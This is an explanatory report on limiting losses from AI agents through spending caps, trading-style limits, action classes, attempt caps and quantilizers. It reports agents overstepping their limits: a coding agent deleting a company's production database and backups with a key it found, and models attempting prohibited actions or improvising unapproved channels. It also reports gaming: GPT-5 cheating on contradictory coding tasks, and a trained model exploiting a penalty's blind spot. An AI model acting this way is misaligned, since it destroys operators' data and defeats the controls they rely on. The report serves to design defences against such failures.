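Breaking even on average is also a low standard. If all 20 copies work every day, they complete 7,300 copy-days a year, and 100 runaways at $1,000 each, a rate of only 1.4%, would exhaust the yearly budget. The retailer would need about 219 clean copy-days to show that *p* is below 1.4%. With a $5,000 cap, 20 runaways would exhaust the budget, and the retailer would need 1,095 clean copy-days.

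### Settling on $1,000

No rule is right for every decision about an agent, and some are poor guides to the size of a cap.

| Rule | Choice in the example | Where it is most useful |
|---|---|---|
| Maximin | No agent | Dangerous abilities that the agent can do without |
| Minimax regret | $5,000, or $1,000 without the $20,000 option | A fixed list on which every option is affordable |
| Hurwicz's rule | No agent or $20,000, depending on the weight | Comparing unlike options when only the extremes are known |
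| Loss limit first | $1,000 with a $2,000 limit | Sizing a cap from a company's accounts |
| Maxmin expected utility | $1,000 if *p* could be 5%, $5,000 if at most 1% | Cases with evidence for an upper limit on *p* |
| Info-gap theory | $1,000 for a $100 target, $5,000 for a $350 target | One doubtful estimate and a firm target |
| Robust decision-making | None by itself | Many uncertainties that affect one another |

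The retailer should set the loss limit first and use the break-even probability as a check. This treats its two unknowns, demand and runaways, in different ways, which Savage thought was normal in practice. He describes a maker of paper napkins who doesn't know the quality of his product or how the public will react to it. Applying minimax regret strictly to both would put him out of business. Savage expected him to use personal judgment about the public and the minimax method only for the product's quality. The retailer can similarly estimate demand from its records and use the loss limit for runaways.

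With a limit of $2,000 per copy per day, that gives a cap of $1,000. The $5,000 cap would earn more if runaways are rare, but a single fault in all 20 copies could cost $100,000 in a day, the entire yearly budget. On an average day without a runaway, the lower cap costs $120 per copy, less whatever the staff save by handling the refunds it blocks.

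## Dividing the total among actions and agents

A cap of $1,000 a day limits what one copy of the refund agent can lose, but the retailer runs 20 copies, and each makes many small payments. The retailer also has to limit single refunds, the total paid to any one customer and the total paid by all the copies together. Trading firms have long had a similar problem, because their software places orders faster than anyone can read them. They use several limits at once, since each catches errors that the others miss.

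| Limit in trading | What it restricts | Error it catches | Counterpart for the retailer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Per order | The size of one order | A mistyped amount | $500 per refund |
| Per position | The total held in one stock or commodity | Many modest orders for the same thing | A total per customer |
| Per day | One trader's or program's losses or volume in a day | A steady series of small errors | $1,000 per copy |
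| Per firm | The combined commitments of all traders and programs | Many programs going wrong together | $20,000 a day for all 20 copies |

### The Market Access Rule

The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US stock markets, made some of these limits compulsory for brokers, the firms that send orders to exchanges. Its Market Access Rule (SEC, 2010) requires a broker to set credit or capital thresholds in advance, both for each customer and for the firm as a whole. The broker's systems must block any order that would exceed a threshold before it reaches the exchange, and must also catch orders that appear to be mistakes, such as duplicates.

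The broker must control these checks itself, with narrow exceptions. Before the rule, some brokers let customers send orders straight to an exchange and trusted them to have their own controls. An operator that relies on an agent to follow a spending instruction is in much the same position as those brokers.

To show why the checks must come before the trade, the SEC imagined a faulty program placing 1,000 orders a second, each for 300 shares at $20. If nobody noticed for two minutes, it would place 120,000 orders worth $720 million. This is the same calculation as on the retailer's exposure sheet, and it doesn't require knowing how often programs fail this way. The SEC left each broker to choose appropriate thresholds.

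### Knight Capital

The SEC first enforced the rule against Knight Capital, a broker that handled about a tenth of all trading in US-listed shares. *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), the SEC order that settled the case, describes what happened on August 1, 2012.

Knight's software split each customer's order into smaller ones and sent those to the exchanges. A counter was supposed to stop it once the customer had all the shares. In 2005, Knight moved the counter to another part of the program, which broke an old feature that the firm no longer used. Nobody retested or deleted the feature. In July 2012, Knight installed new software that reused the switch for the old feature, but the technician missed one of the eight servers. When the market opened, the switch turned on the old feature on that server, and the server kept sending orders after customers had their shares.

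In 45 minutes, Knight turned 212 customer orders into millions of orders and more than 4 million trades, or about 19,000 for each customer order. The average trade was only about 100 shares, so a limit on the size of each order would probably have stopped very few. Knight ended up with $3.5 billion of unwanted shares in 80 companies and had sold $3.15 billion of shares it didn't own in 74 others. It lost more than $460 million.

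Knight had a $2 million limit on the account where the unexplained trades were collecting, and its unwanted positions came to more than 3,000 times that. But nothing connected the limit to the software that sent the orders. Senior staff could see the positions growing on a monitoring screen, but the screen didn't display the limits, raised no alarm and fell behind when trading was heavy. The firm knew how to build an automatic shutdown, because one of its trading groups already had one that shut down some strategies when losses passed a limit.

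An operator can easily make the same mistake with agents, because a budget shown on a dashboard will not stop a payment unless the payment software checks it. Knight's position limits also left out orders that had been sent but not yet filled. A budget for agents has the same gap if it counts only finished payments, so the software should reserve the cost of each action before the agent takes it.

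Knight's staff made things worse when they tried to repair the system while it was still trading. They removed the new software from the seven servers where it was working properly. That left the old feature on those servers too, and the servers began to fail in the same way. Someone who reverts a misbehaving agent to an earlier version could likewise spread a fault to every copy, so the cap should stay in place during repairs.

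Knight had missed earlier warnings. An internal system sent staff 97 emails mentioning the error before the market opened, and nobody acted on them (SEC, 2013). The previous October, Knight had lost nearly $7.5 million when a trading desk used test data by mistake. It fixed that fault but did not consider how to stop a different one. A firm-wide limit connected to order entry would have stopped the August trading early, whatever the cause.

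### Citigroup

Citigroup's London trading business had limits that automatically blocked orders, but none applied to the total. The Prudential Regulation Authority's *Final Notice* (2024), from one of two UK regulators that fined the firm, describes how a trader tried to sell $58 million of European shares on May 2, 2022. The trader typed 58 million into the field for index units instead of the one for dollars. Each unit was worth about $7,700, so the software created a basket of orders in 349 stocks worth $444 billion. The trader checked the value in another field, which showed −58 million because a price feed was down and the software had used −1 as the price.

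The software then produced 711 warnings in a single window that showed 18 at a time. Sixty-five were hard blocks. The other 646 were soft, and the trader could dismiss them all without scrolling down to read them.

The firm's controls blocked $255 billion of the basket, according to the other regulator's announcement (FCA, 2024). The remaining $189 billion ($196 billion according to the Prudential Regulation Authority) went to a program designed to sell shares gradually through the day. Other automatic checks suspended most of those orders. The firm had sold $1.4 billion of shares by the time the trader noticed the mistake and cancelled the rest, about 15 minutes after entering the basket. Neither of the two teams that were supposed to watch for such errors alerted the trader.

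A hard block on the total value of a basket would have rejected the whole order. Citigroup's New York desk had used one for about nine years, but the London desk had only a soft limit of $100 million. Even that limit didn't work properly, because the software couldn't calculate the total without the price feed. It reported this at the bottom of the list of warnings and let the trader continue. If software cannot work out whether an action fits an agent's budget, it should refuse the action.

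London did have a hard limit of $2 billion on each stock in a basket, so a basket of 349 stocks could reach $698 billion without exceeding it. Citigroup later cut the limit to $250 million. Tightening the limit on each item is a poor substitute for limiting the total, because the new limit would still allow a basket of $87 billion, about 1,500 times what the trader meant to sell.

A supervisor who approves an agent's refunds in batches should see the total before deciding, and a hard cap should apply to that total whatever the supervisor decides.

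Linklaters' *The Citi fat finger fines ... and UI design*, a law firm's reading of the case, lists four hard blocks that UK regulators now expect. They cover the total value of a basket, the value of each stock, the size of an order compared with usual daily trading, and how far its price is from the expected price. The retailer could adapt all four to refunds by limiting the total of a batch and the size of each refund, blocking a sudden jump in refunds for one product, and refusing to refund more than the customer paid.

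### Where the comparison with trading fails

A trader who buys the wrong shares can resell them. Knight lost about $460 million on $6.65 billion of unwanted positions, roughly 7 cents on the dollar. If it had sent the same amount to strangers as refunds, it might have recovered very little. A trading firm can therefore allow positions much larger than the loss it could bear, but the retailer should assume that it will lose the full amount of every wrongful refund.

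Trading firms can also revalue their positions throughout the day because shares have market prices, whereas a deleted record or a promise emailed to a customer has none. A trader who has bought too much can sell the excess, but an agent that wrongly pays one customer's refund doesn't make up for it by wrongly refusing another's. A budget for agents should therefore add up harmful actions without subtracting errors in the opposite direction.

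### Position limits and who counts as one trader

An operator who limits a total has to decide whose actions to add together. Futures markets have dealt with this for decades. A futures contract is an agreement to buy or sell something, such as wheat, at a set price on a later date, and a position limit caps how many contracts one trader may hold. The limit is meant to keep very large positions from distorting prices, especially near the delivery date, when a trader who is owed more wheat than anyone can deliver could demand almost any price.

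The Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which regulates these markets in the US, limits how many contracts a trader can hold in each of 25 commodities. *Position Limits for Derivatives* (2021) sets the limit for contracts in their delivery month to at most 25% of the deliverable supply, the amount of the commodity available for delivery under the contract. The exchange estimates the supply and the CFTC checks the estimate. If there were enough wheat to fulfil 4,000 contracts, no trader could hold more than 1,000. Some limits tighten as the end of trading approaches. For crude oil, the limit falls from 6,000 contracts to 5,000 and then 4,000 over the last few days.

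For earlier months, the CFTC sets limits on only nine farm products. It bases them on open interest, the number of contracts currently outstanding. The limit is 10% of the first 50,000 contracts plus 2.5% of the rest, so in a market with 450,000 contracts it would be 5,000 plus 10,000, or 15,000. Both formulas are based on the size of the market, so nobody has to estimate the chance that a trader will try to manipulate it. The retailer similarly based its budget on what its finances could absorb.

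Businesses that use futures to reduce a risk they already have are allowed to exceed the limits. A grain company with a million bushels in storage, for example, may sell futures to protect itself if the price falls. The law firm Sullivan & Cromwell also lists exemptions for some positions involving financial distress, some natural gas positions and older swaps (privately negotiated contracts). The retailer could make a comparable exception for a product recall, since its sales records would show the most customers could properly claim.

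A trader could evade a position limit by splitting a position across several accounts, so exchanges add related accounts together. CME Group's *Position Limits* says an exchange counts all the accounts that one person controls, or owns at least 10% of, as a single position. *Little News is Good News* (2026), a presentation by FIA, the futures industry's trade association, says the CFTC's rule also covers anyone who holds or controls accounts with "substantially identical trading strategies". Exceeding a limit is an offense even if the trader did not intend to.

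The retailer's 20 copies would count as one trader under the tests of control and identical strategy. A company and its subsidiary can be treated separately only if neither knows the other's trading decisions, they use independently developed trading systems, and they do not share the employees who control their trading. Agents that run on the same model with the same instructions would fail such a test, even if they worked for different departments.

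Regulators have found the rule on identical strategies awkward in practice. Ropes & Gray's *Welcome Relief CFTC Staff Extends No-Action Relief on Position Aggregation Requirements* (2025) reports that CFTC staff will not recommend enforcing the rule unless a trader willfully circumvents the limits. An agent operator would find such a rule easier to apply because it knows which model and instructions each of its agents uses.

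Separate limits for separate markets also add up. In natural gas, a trader may hold 2,000 cash-settled contracts on each of three exchanges, another 2,000 in swaps, and 2,000 for physical delivery. The total is 10,000, five times any single limit. Similarly, an agent with a $1,000 cap on refunds and a $1,000 cap on store credit can give away $2,000.

A limit on only one market can shift activity to another. In August 2006, the exchange NYMEX ordered the hedge fund Amaranth to reduce its natural gas positions. According to testimony by NYMEX, Amaranth then sharply increased its positions on a rival market, ICE, which had no duty to limit them. A report by the Senate Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs Committee also describes the move. The fund collapsed that September. Similarly, a customer whom the agent refuses a refund may ask for store credit instead, so the retailer should count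 both toward the same cap.

### Whether position limits work

Economists disagree about whether position limits make prices steadier. In *Statement on the Commodity Futures Trading Commission Position Limits Literature Review*, Conaway (2016) published a draft review by CFTC economists that the agency had declined to release. The review covered the studies submitted to the CFTC on both sides and concluded that "none is conclusive". Many of these markets have had limits since 1938, so researchers have no good record of how prices would behave without limits. Researchers can also rarely tell from trading data whether someone was speculating or protecting a business.

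Sanders and Irwin (2014) examined one index fund's daily positions in 13 US farm markets, found no link between its trades and market returns, and argued against new limits. Giancarlo, in *Keynote Address of CFTC Commissioner J. Christopher Giancarlo before the EnergyRisk Summit*, objected that the CFTC was using two episodes from decades earlier, in silver and natural gas, to justify limits on 28 contracts. He added that both involved manipulation rather than excessive speculation. The CFTC's economists accepted that very large positions can endanger a market but thought the danger varied by market.

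This dispute is about how limits affect prices, so it doesn't cast doubt on whether a working cap can limit a retailer's losses. It does show that a limit is hard to judge if it has always been in place. A company that caps all its agents from the first day will never see what they would have done without caps, but it can at least record every refund the cap blocks and have someone check later how many were proper.

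### Twenty copies of one agent

If each of *N* copies has a hard cap of *B* dollars a day, together they can lose at most *N* × *B*. For the retailer, that is 20 × $1,000, or $20,000 a day. The limit holds whether the copies fail separately or all together. Each copy would reach its cap after two $500 refunds, so at full speed the copies could lose the whole $20,000 in about two minutes.

Correlated failure makes the worst daily loss far more likely, but no larger. Suppose, for illustration, that each copy has a 1% chance of failing on any day and that a copy that fails pays out its full cap. The table compares copies that fail independently with copies that always fail together.

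| | Independent failures | All copies fail together |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of any loss on a given day | 18% | 1% |
| Chance of losing the full $20,000 on a given day | Practically zero | 1% |
| Average daily loss | $200 | $200 |
| Chance of losing $100,000 or more in a year | Well under 1% | About 30% |

The average loss is the same in both columns, but if all the copies fail together, five bad days are enough to use up the yearly budget of $100,000. Copies that share a model, instructions and payment software are probably much closer to the right-hand column. Running some of them on a different model might help, but it wouldn't protect against a fault in the payment software. Insurers cap their losses from any one cause to guard against the same problem.

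The calculation also assumes that *N* stays at 20. Many companies use software that starts extra copies when demand rises. If a flood of fraudulent requests caused it to start 80 more, each with its own $1,000 cap, the worst daily loss would rise to $100,000. The retailer therefore needs an aggregate limit of $20,000 as well as the cap on each copy. With 20 copies, the aggregate limit never blocks a payment that the separate caps would allow, but it limits the loss if the number of copies grows or one copy's counter fails.

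Agents that can start other agents raise the same problem. Suppose an agent with $1,000 left to spend delegates a job to five others. If the only rule is that none of the five may have a larger budget than the first, they could still spend $5,000 in total. Their budgets have to come out of the original $1,000.

### Separate caps or a shared pool

The retailer could let all 20 copies draw on a shared pool of $20,000 a day instead of giving each copy $1,000. The worst daily loss would be the same, but the pool would handle uneven demand better. Suppose ten copies each receive $600 of valid refund requests in a day and the other ten each receive $1,400. Separate caps would block $400 at each busier copy, or $4,000 in all, while leaving $4,000 unused at the others, but the pool would cover every refund.

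However, one faulty copy could spend the entire pool, losing up to $20,000 instead of $1,000 and leaving the other 19 copies nothing for honest customers. If failures are independent and each copy has a 1% chance of one per day, the average daily loss could rise from $200 to about $3,640. If all the copies always fail together, the average is $200 under either arrangement. The pool is therefore most dangerous when most failures affect only one copy.

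A compromise is to keep the $20,000 pool but cap each copy at, say, $2,000 a day. One runaway copy could then cost at most $2,000 a day, and the ten busier copies could still pay out $1,400 each. The software also has to prevent two copies from spending the same last $500 at once.

The retailer can get most of the benefit of a pool without one if the software that assigns customers to copies sends each new request to a copy with enough money left. Separate $1,000 caps would then block few proper refunds until the copies had used nearly all of the $20,000. The software would also pass a fraudster from one copy to the next, which is another reason to limit what each customer can receive.

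### Splitting a large action into small ones

A limit on single actions can fail even when nobody is trying to get around it. Suppose a customer is owed $1,500 and the refund tool rejects anything over $500. A helpful agent might issue three refunds of $500, although the limit was meant to have a person handle large refunds.

The Prudential Regulation Authority also recounts that Citigroup's staff did something similar in May 2018. A client wanted the firm to buy and sell the same 3.5 million shares at the day's closing price, to move them from an account at another bank. The exchange rejected the purchase because it exceeded a limit of €20 million per order. Staff split the order in two and resubmitted both parts. This was an accepted practice, and Citigroup later improved its software to avoid breaching such limits.

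Only the first part of the purchase, for 2 million shares, arrived before the closing auction ended. The exchange had rejected the matching sale, and nobody noticed until the auction was over. The purchase pushed up the price, which fell back the next morning, and Citigroup lost $2.7 million. The monitoring software hadn't shown staff that the orders belonged together. If an agent splits a job into several payments, the software should check that the whole job fits the budget before allowing the first payment.

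To catch splitting, the retailer has to decide which refunds are related. It could add them up by order number and refuse any refund that would take the total above what the customer paid. That would catch repeated refunds for the same purchase, but not one person claiming on many orders, so the retailer should also keep totals for each customer account and payment card. The copies must share these totals. Otherwise a fraudster could ask each of the 20 copies for $500 and collect $10,000, while every copy's records showed a single refund within its limits.

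A determined fraudster can use different accounts and cards, and no list of identifiers will catch every connection. The caps on each copy and on the whole group still work, because they count every refund, whoever receives it. But someone who took $900 a day from one copy would stay below its $1,000 daily cap and have $328,500 after a year. The retailer therefore also has to add up the losses it discovers and compare them with its yearly budget.

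## Capping attempts and irreversible actions

A cap on refunds limits only the money an agent pays out, so it cannot stop damage that involves no payment. On April 24, 2026, a coding agent deleted the live database of PocketOS, a small company that makes booking software for car-rental firms. The founder, Jer Crane, describes the incident in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*. The agent, Cursor running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, was doing a routine job in a test environment when it hit a credential problem. It tried to fix the problem by deleting a storage volume at Railway, PocketOS's hosting company, using a key to Railway's systems that it had found in an unrelated file. A single request deleted the data and the backups in nine seconds.

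A spending cap would not have registered the deletion, and a limit on repeated actions would not have helped because the agent needed only one action. The next morning, customers arrived to collect cars and the rental firms had no record of them. The newest backup Crane could restore was three months old, and more than 30 hours after the deletion, Railway could not tell him whether recovery was possible. Railway had recovered the data by April 27, according to Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database gets their data* (2026). The deletion was still irreversible in the sense used here, because PocketOS could not undo it alone.

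Crane had created the key only to manage web domains and complains that every Railway key gives full access. Railway's Mahmoud Abdelwahab replies in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that* that narrower keys existed, but that the company had not made the choice obvious. Both may be right, because most of the narrower keys limit which projects the holder can reach but not what the holder can do there. A key limited to one project could apparently still have deleted that project's database.

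Railway's website already delayed deletions by 48 hours, but requests sent directly to its systems took effect at once. Railway now applies the delay to both. Anyone who notices a deletion within 48 hours can undo it, but a volume deleted on a Friday afternoon would still be gone by Sunday afternoon.

### Sorting actions by what they change

An operator has to identify dangerous actions before capping them. *Insuring Every Action* (Chen, 2026) sorts everything an agent can do into seven classes. Each class has a safe default, a harmless action that software carries out in place of any action that would exceed the budget.

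| Class | Example | Safe default |
|---|---|---|
| Read only | Looking up an order | The action itself |
| Additive write | Saving an internal note | The action itself |
| Low monetary | Giving a small store credit | The action itself |
| Modifying write | Changing an address | Show the change without making it |
| Destructive | Deleting a database table | Log the proposed deletion |
| High monetary | Paying a large refund | Draft the payment for a person to approve |
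| External commitment | Emailing a customer | Pass the request to a person |

Software can assign the class by asking four questions in order:

1. Does the action commit anyone outside the operator's control? If so, it is an external commitment.
2. Does it move money? If so, a fixed threshold decides whether it is high or low monetary.
3. Does it overwrite or remove data? If so, it is a modifying write if the operator can reverse it and destructive if not.
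4. Does it add data? If so, it is an additive write. Anything left is read only.

The order of the classes matters when an action fits two of them. A bank transfer that also notifies a supplier counts as an external commitment, because a company can put a price on a lost payment more easily than on an obligation to someone else. Railway's 48-hour delay would move volume deletion from the destructive class to the modifying one.

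The operator has to fix the safe defaults and the money threshold in advance. Otherwise, Chen explains in the companion theory paper, an operator could wait to see how much risk an action is assigned and then pick the default that makes it look least risky by comparison. The threshold also doesn't depend on the size of the budget, so a larger budget doesn't change which refunds count as large.

The first three classes are too permissive. Under these rules, each of the Replit agent's 4,000 invented user records would count as an addition and use none of the risk budget, and so would a new administrator account. An operator should therefore limit the number of additions and put any change to permissions in a separate class.

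Small payments have the same weakness. Chen tested a $500 refund that needed 675 units of budget, so a budget of 500 blocked it. But when Chen split the refund into ten $50 coupons, each counted as low monetary and all ten went through. Chen then calculated the total budget used from the customer's running total, *E*, as 1.5 × (*E* − $50), with none used below $50. Under this formula, the first coupon uses no budget and the other nine use 75 units each, for the same total of 675. Splitting a payment doesn't change the total budget it uses.

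Even then, a budget of 500 would allow seven coupons and block the eighth. Chen's remedy is to calculate how much of the budget the whole set would use before allowing the first coupon, which works only if the software can detect in advance that the coupons belong together.

A tool's name can also hide what it does. In another of Chen's tests, an agent sent a command to delete a table through a general-purpose database tool. The software classed the command as an external commitment, counted 230 against a budget of 500 and let it run. An ordinary deletion would have counted as 1,000 and exceeded the budget. Chen fixed this by having the software read the command and class it by its effect. The fix covers only the forms of command Chen tested, so giving the agent a login without permission to delete tables is safer.

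### What a general budget will buy

Chen's software gives an agent one budget for all its actions. Before each action in the four riskier classes, it sets aside a reserve, a cautious estimate of how much more the action could lose than its safe default. If the reserve fits within the remaining budget, the action goes ahead. Otherwise, the software carries out the safe default. It doesn't return the reserve when an action turns out well.

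One of Chen's experiments simulated customer service in five scenarios: a routine refund, a refund flagged as possible fraud, a small goodwill coupon, a change of address and a request to delete an account. The simulator penalized wrongly refusing a customer as well as wrongly paying one, because otherwise blocking everything would look ideal. Chen also measured "authority", the share of actions with side effects that the software let through, giving more weight to riskier classes of action and larger sums.

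| Limit | Authority released | Mean loss |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.00 | $302 |
| Fixed cap on each action | 0.747 | $287 |
| Depleting budget of 100 | 0.20 | $13 |
| Depleting budget of 200 | 0.40 | $42 |
| Depleting budget of 400 | 0.63 | $52 |
| Depleting budget of 700 | 0.77 | $147 |
| Depleting budget of 1,000 | 1.00 | $302 |

The fixed cap blocked about a quarter of the authority but prevented only 5% of the loss. A depleting budget of 700 released slightly more authority with about half the loss. This supports counting the total as well as each action, but the evidence is weak because Chen invented the losses and each scenario makes up a fifth of the mean, so a $700 difference in one scenario would account for the entire gap.

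Another, larger experiment used a real database. Chen recorded 30 runs by each of three language models on each of four maintenance tasks, 360 in all, without blocking any of the agents' actions. Chen then replayed the same proposed actions at different budgets, so any difference in the results came from the budget and not from chance variation in the models. The losses were again invented.

| Budget | Mean loss | Runs with a destructive action |
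|---|---|---|
| 5,250 | $0 | 0% |
| 5,750 | $153 | 0% |
| 6,250 | $227 | 0% |
| 6,500 | $947 | 53% |
| 8,000 | $948 | 53% |

Increasing the budget by 4%, from 6,250 to 6,500, quadrupled the loss. Deleting a table required a reserve of about 6,400, so only the larger budget allowed it. At 6,500, the mean loss was about 88% of the loss with no limit.

Chen found a similar jump in 30 published records of an agent handling airline bookings. A rough measure of loss rose from 25 to 356 between budgets of 500 and 750, as the budget became large enough to allow flight reservations. The budget needed to release half of the agent's authority ranged from 289 for refunds to 6,457 for the database, so an operator cannot copy a figure from one job to another.

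A separate cap of zero on deletions solves a problem that changing the general budget would not. Ordinary edits to the database began to go through at a budget of around 5,750. If each edit needs a reserve of about that size, an agent making two edits needs about 11,500, which is more than enough to delete a table instead. With the cap in place, the operator can make the general budget as large as the edits require, while a person handles the deletions that the software logs.

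It makes sense to restrict the worst action first. Chen proves that giving an agent another irreversible action raises the capital needed for the worst case only if that action is worse than everything the agent can already do. By the same reasoning, banning the second-worst action leaves the worst case unchanged. If an agent can delete the whole storage volume, banning it from deleting single tables does little for the operator.

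A reserve is also only as reliable as the estimate used to set it, since Chen's guarantee requires a valid bound at every step. In a live version of the database test, deleting the wrong table cost $1,350, about a fifth of the reserve, but the simulator's author had chosen that cost. At PocketOS, nobody could have said beforehand what losing the database would cost, but a cap of zero would not have required an estimate.

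### How many attempts to allow

An agent that cannot finish a task may also exceed its permitted scope by trying one route after another until it finds one that its operator never approved. Bouke gives a formula for this risk, but Bouke's audit found no published evaluation with all the data needed to apply it.

Let *e* be the chance that an attempt has an effect outside the agent's scope. Let *h* be the chance that an attempt ends the run for any reason, including approved completion, a safe stop or an out-of-scope effect. The agent reaches attempt *t* only if none of the earlier attempts ended the run, which has a probability of (1 − *h*)^(*t* − 1). The chance that it oversteps on attempt *t* is therefore *e*(1 − *h*)^(*t* − 1). Adding this up over *K* attempts gives

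(*e*/*h*)[1 − (1 − *h*)^*K*].

Setting this equal to the risk the operator will tolerate, ε, and solving for *K* gives the largest cap:

*K* = ln(1 − ε*h*/*e*) / ln(1 − *h*), rounded down.

If ε is at least *e*/*h*, the formula sets no limit, because the risk would stay within the tolerance even with endless attempts. Suppose *e* is 0.001, *h* is 0.1 and the operator will accept a 0.5% chance of an out-of-scope effect in a run (ε = 0.005). The formula gives 6.58, so the cap is six attempts. The next table compares this with two cases in which the operator has misjudged one of the chances.

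| Case | Chance within 6 attempts | Chance within 100 attempts | Largest cap for a 0.5% tolerance |
|---|---|---|---|
| *e* = 0.001, *h* = 0.1 | 0.47% | 1.0% | 6 |
| *e* = 0.003, *h* = 0.1 | 1.4% | 3.0% | 1 |
| *e* = 0.001, *h* = 0.02 | 0.57% | 4.3% | 5 |

An operator who underestimates *e* threefold would allow six attempts when the tolerance permits only one. Operators rarely know *e* to within a factor of three, so the formula is a poor way to choose an exact number of attempts, but it is still useful for seeing which changes reduce the risk.

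More attempts never make a run safer, so a tolerance can only set a maximum number of attempts. With a cap as low as six, *h* hardly matters, because the chance of overstepping cannot exceed *K* × *e*. An operator therefore needs only an upper limit on *e*. By the rule of three, 3,600 independent clean attempts would put *e* below about 0.083% with 95% confidence, which is low enough for a cap of six, provided later attempts resemble the tested ones.

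With a loose cap, the chance of overstepping depends heavily on *h*. In the table's last row, the agent rarely finishes or gives up, as might happen on a task that is impossible within its permissions. Over 100 attempts, its chance of overstepping is more than four times that in the first row. Bouke discusses an OpenAI test with 898 tasks, in which agents improvised a message board that nobody had approved. Of those tasks, 198 had never been solved by any model, and Bouke calculates that an unsolved task was about 47 times as likely as a solved one to come up on the board. An attempt cap is probably most useful on tasks like these, and it gives up little there because further attempts are unlikely to succeed.

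Giving an agent a way to stop may also help. Bouke cites a test in which GPT-5 cheated on 54% of deliberately contradictory coding tasks, but on only 9% when it could flag a task for a person. The option may have encouraged the model to stop or changed how it approached the task, and the published figures are not enough to tell which. The stop also has to work. In one incident Bouke reviewed, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 tried to abandon its task, but a faulty setting kept the run going, and the model tried to give up seven more times.

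The operator can also reduce *e* directly. Bouke defines it as the chance that the agent tries something out of scope multiplied by the chance that the attempt succeeds, so halving either halves *e*. In one study that Bouke cites, a model attempted prohibited actions in 82% of runs and succeeded in 41% of runs, so its surroundings stopped it in about half of the runs in which it tried. Better instructions may make attempts less likely, but removing a permission can reduce the chance of success to zero for that action, however often the agent tries it.

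The formula assumes that *e* and *h* stay constant across attempts. Bouke mentions studies in which research agents tried shortcuts more often over successive rounds of feedback. If *e* rises like this, a cap based on its early value will be too high. An agent may also behave differently if it knows how many attempts remain, so results measured with a cap of ten may not apply to a cap of three.

The tolerance applies to a single run, too. At 0.47% a run, 1,000 runs would produce about five out-of-scope effects on average. If 20 copies each make one run, the chance that at least one causes an out-of-scope effect is about 9% if they are independent. If they share faults, it could be from 0.47% to 9.4%. A cap that looks strict for one run may be too loose for a busy service, especially if the out-of-scope effect could be a deleted database.

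### Staying close to a trusted baseline

A ban works only for actions that somebody has thought of. Jessica Taylor, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposed a way to limit the others by tying an agent's choices to those of someone the operator already trusts. MIRI's *New paper* (2015) summarizes the method, which Taylor called a quantilizer:

1. Start with a baseline, such as the actions a human clerk might take, with a probability for each.
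2. Rank the actions by how well they serve the agent's goal.
3. Keep the highest-ranked actions whose baseline probabilities add up to a chosen share, *q*.
4. Pick one of these at random, in proportion to its baseline probability.

A quantilizer is at most 1/*q* times as likely as a clerk to take any given action, so its expected harm is at most 1/*q* times the clerk's.

Suppose that in one decision out of 100,000, a clerk deletes the wrong file and causes a $50,000 loss. The expected harm is 50 cents a decision. A quantilizer that chooses from the top 10% of actions would cause at most $5 of expected harm a decision, and one that chooses from the top 1% would cause at most $50. An agent that always took the highest-scoring action could lose $50,000 every time if deleting the file scored highest. The operator can calculate these limits from the harm its clerks do, which it may have years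 of records on, without knowing how often the agent would go wrong.

A quantilizer's limit on risk applies to a single choice, and MIRI notes that quantilizers do badly in repeated games. With *q* at 10%, a harm that takes two bad choices in a row could become 100 times as likely, and one that takes three could become 1,000 times as likely. A quantilizer would therefore need a cap on the number of choices it makes.

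The baseline is harder to get right. Nobody has a complete list of what a clerk might do, so a developer would probably use a model trained to imitate clerks. *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (Cohen, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) explains why this can fail. The paper studies a closely related method, common in training language models, that penalizes a model for departing from a base model trained to predict what people write. In an unfamiliar situation, a careful imitator has no evidence to rule out actions that the person would never take. Suppose a clerk would never wipe the database, but the imitator gives that action a probability of one in 1,000 after a strange error message. With *q* at 1%, a quantilizer could wipe the database one time in ten.

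More training data helps little, because simple events that have never happened before keep occurring however long the training record is. Cohen and colleagues prove that, in their mathematical setting, a model can wait for such an event and then pursue its goal almost without restraint, at only a small penalty. They also trained a language model, Mixtral, with such a penalty and found that it exploited the imitator's uncertainty. They call the result bad but not catastrophic. They would prefer an imitator that requests help when uncertain, but they could not test this because an exact version would take too much computation to run.

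A hard cap of zero deletions avoids relying on a model's prediction of what a clerk would do. It is also much easier to implement for a company that rents its model and cannot change how the model chooses actions.

### The retailer's action budget

The retailer already caps what each copy may pay out at $1,000 a day, and it can now limit actions as well. Refunds are also irreversible, but the retailer keeps the money cap for them because allowing none would leave the agents with little to do.

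| Action | Limit for each copy | What happens at the limit |
|---|---|---|
| Looking up an order | One record per request, 60 an hour | The request waits for a person |
| Saving a note | 100 a day | A person checks for a runaway |
| Changing an address | 20 a day | The software shows a person the proposed change |
| Paying a refund or store credit | $1,000 a day in total, and three tries per order | The software drafts the payment for approval |
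| Sending an email outside the fixed template | Zero | The software saves a draft |
| Exporting the database | Zero | The software logs the request |
| Deleting a customer's account | Zero | The software logs the request |
| Changing permissions | Zero | The software logs the request |

The retailer can adjust the limits on notes and address changes after looking at its busiest days. Three tries per order allow for an occasional fault in the payment service. All copies of the agent must share the count so that a customer cannot get three more tries by starting a new conversation. The count should include payment requests that seem to fail, since some may still have paid the customer.

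## Running the budget over time: stopping, refilling and raising it

A cap limits what an agent can lose, but it doesn't determine when an agent that is making no progress should hand its task to a person. Suppose each attempt at a task costs $3 and a person would do the job for $60. The agent might succeed on the next attempt, on the fiftieth or never. Computer scientists call this the ski-rental problem, after a skier who must choose between renting skis each day and buying a pair without knowing how many days they will ski.

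### When to hand a task to a person

The standard rule is to stop once the attempts have cost as much as the person would, which here is after 20 attempts. If the agent succeeds by then, the operator has paid the least it could have. If not, the operator pays $60 for the attempts and $60 for the person, or $120 instead of the $60 it would have paid by going straight to the person. The total is therefore never more than twice the cost of the best choice in hindsight.

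Other fixed stopping points can do worse in the worst case. An agent that stops after 10 attempts costs $90, including the person's fee, and if the eleventh attempt would have worked, the job could have cost $33. An agent that stops after 40 attempts can cost $180, three times the cost of the best choice.

Choosing the stopping point at random does better on average. Karlin, Manasse and colleagues prove in *Competitive Randomized Algorithms for Non-Uniform Problems* that the best possible ratio is then *e*/(*e* − 1), or about 1.58. Later stopping points are more likely, with a 38% chance of stopping in the first half of the 20 attempts. The average cost of a task that the agent cannot do falls from $120 to about $95, although an unlucky draw can still cost nearly $120. The result assumes that nobody can adjust the task after seeing the draw.

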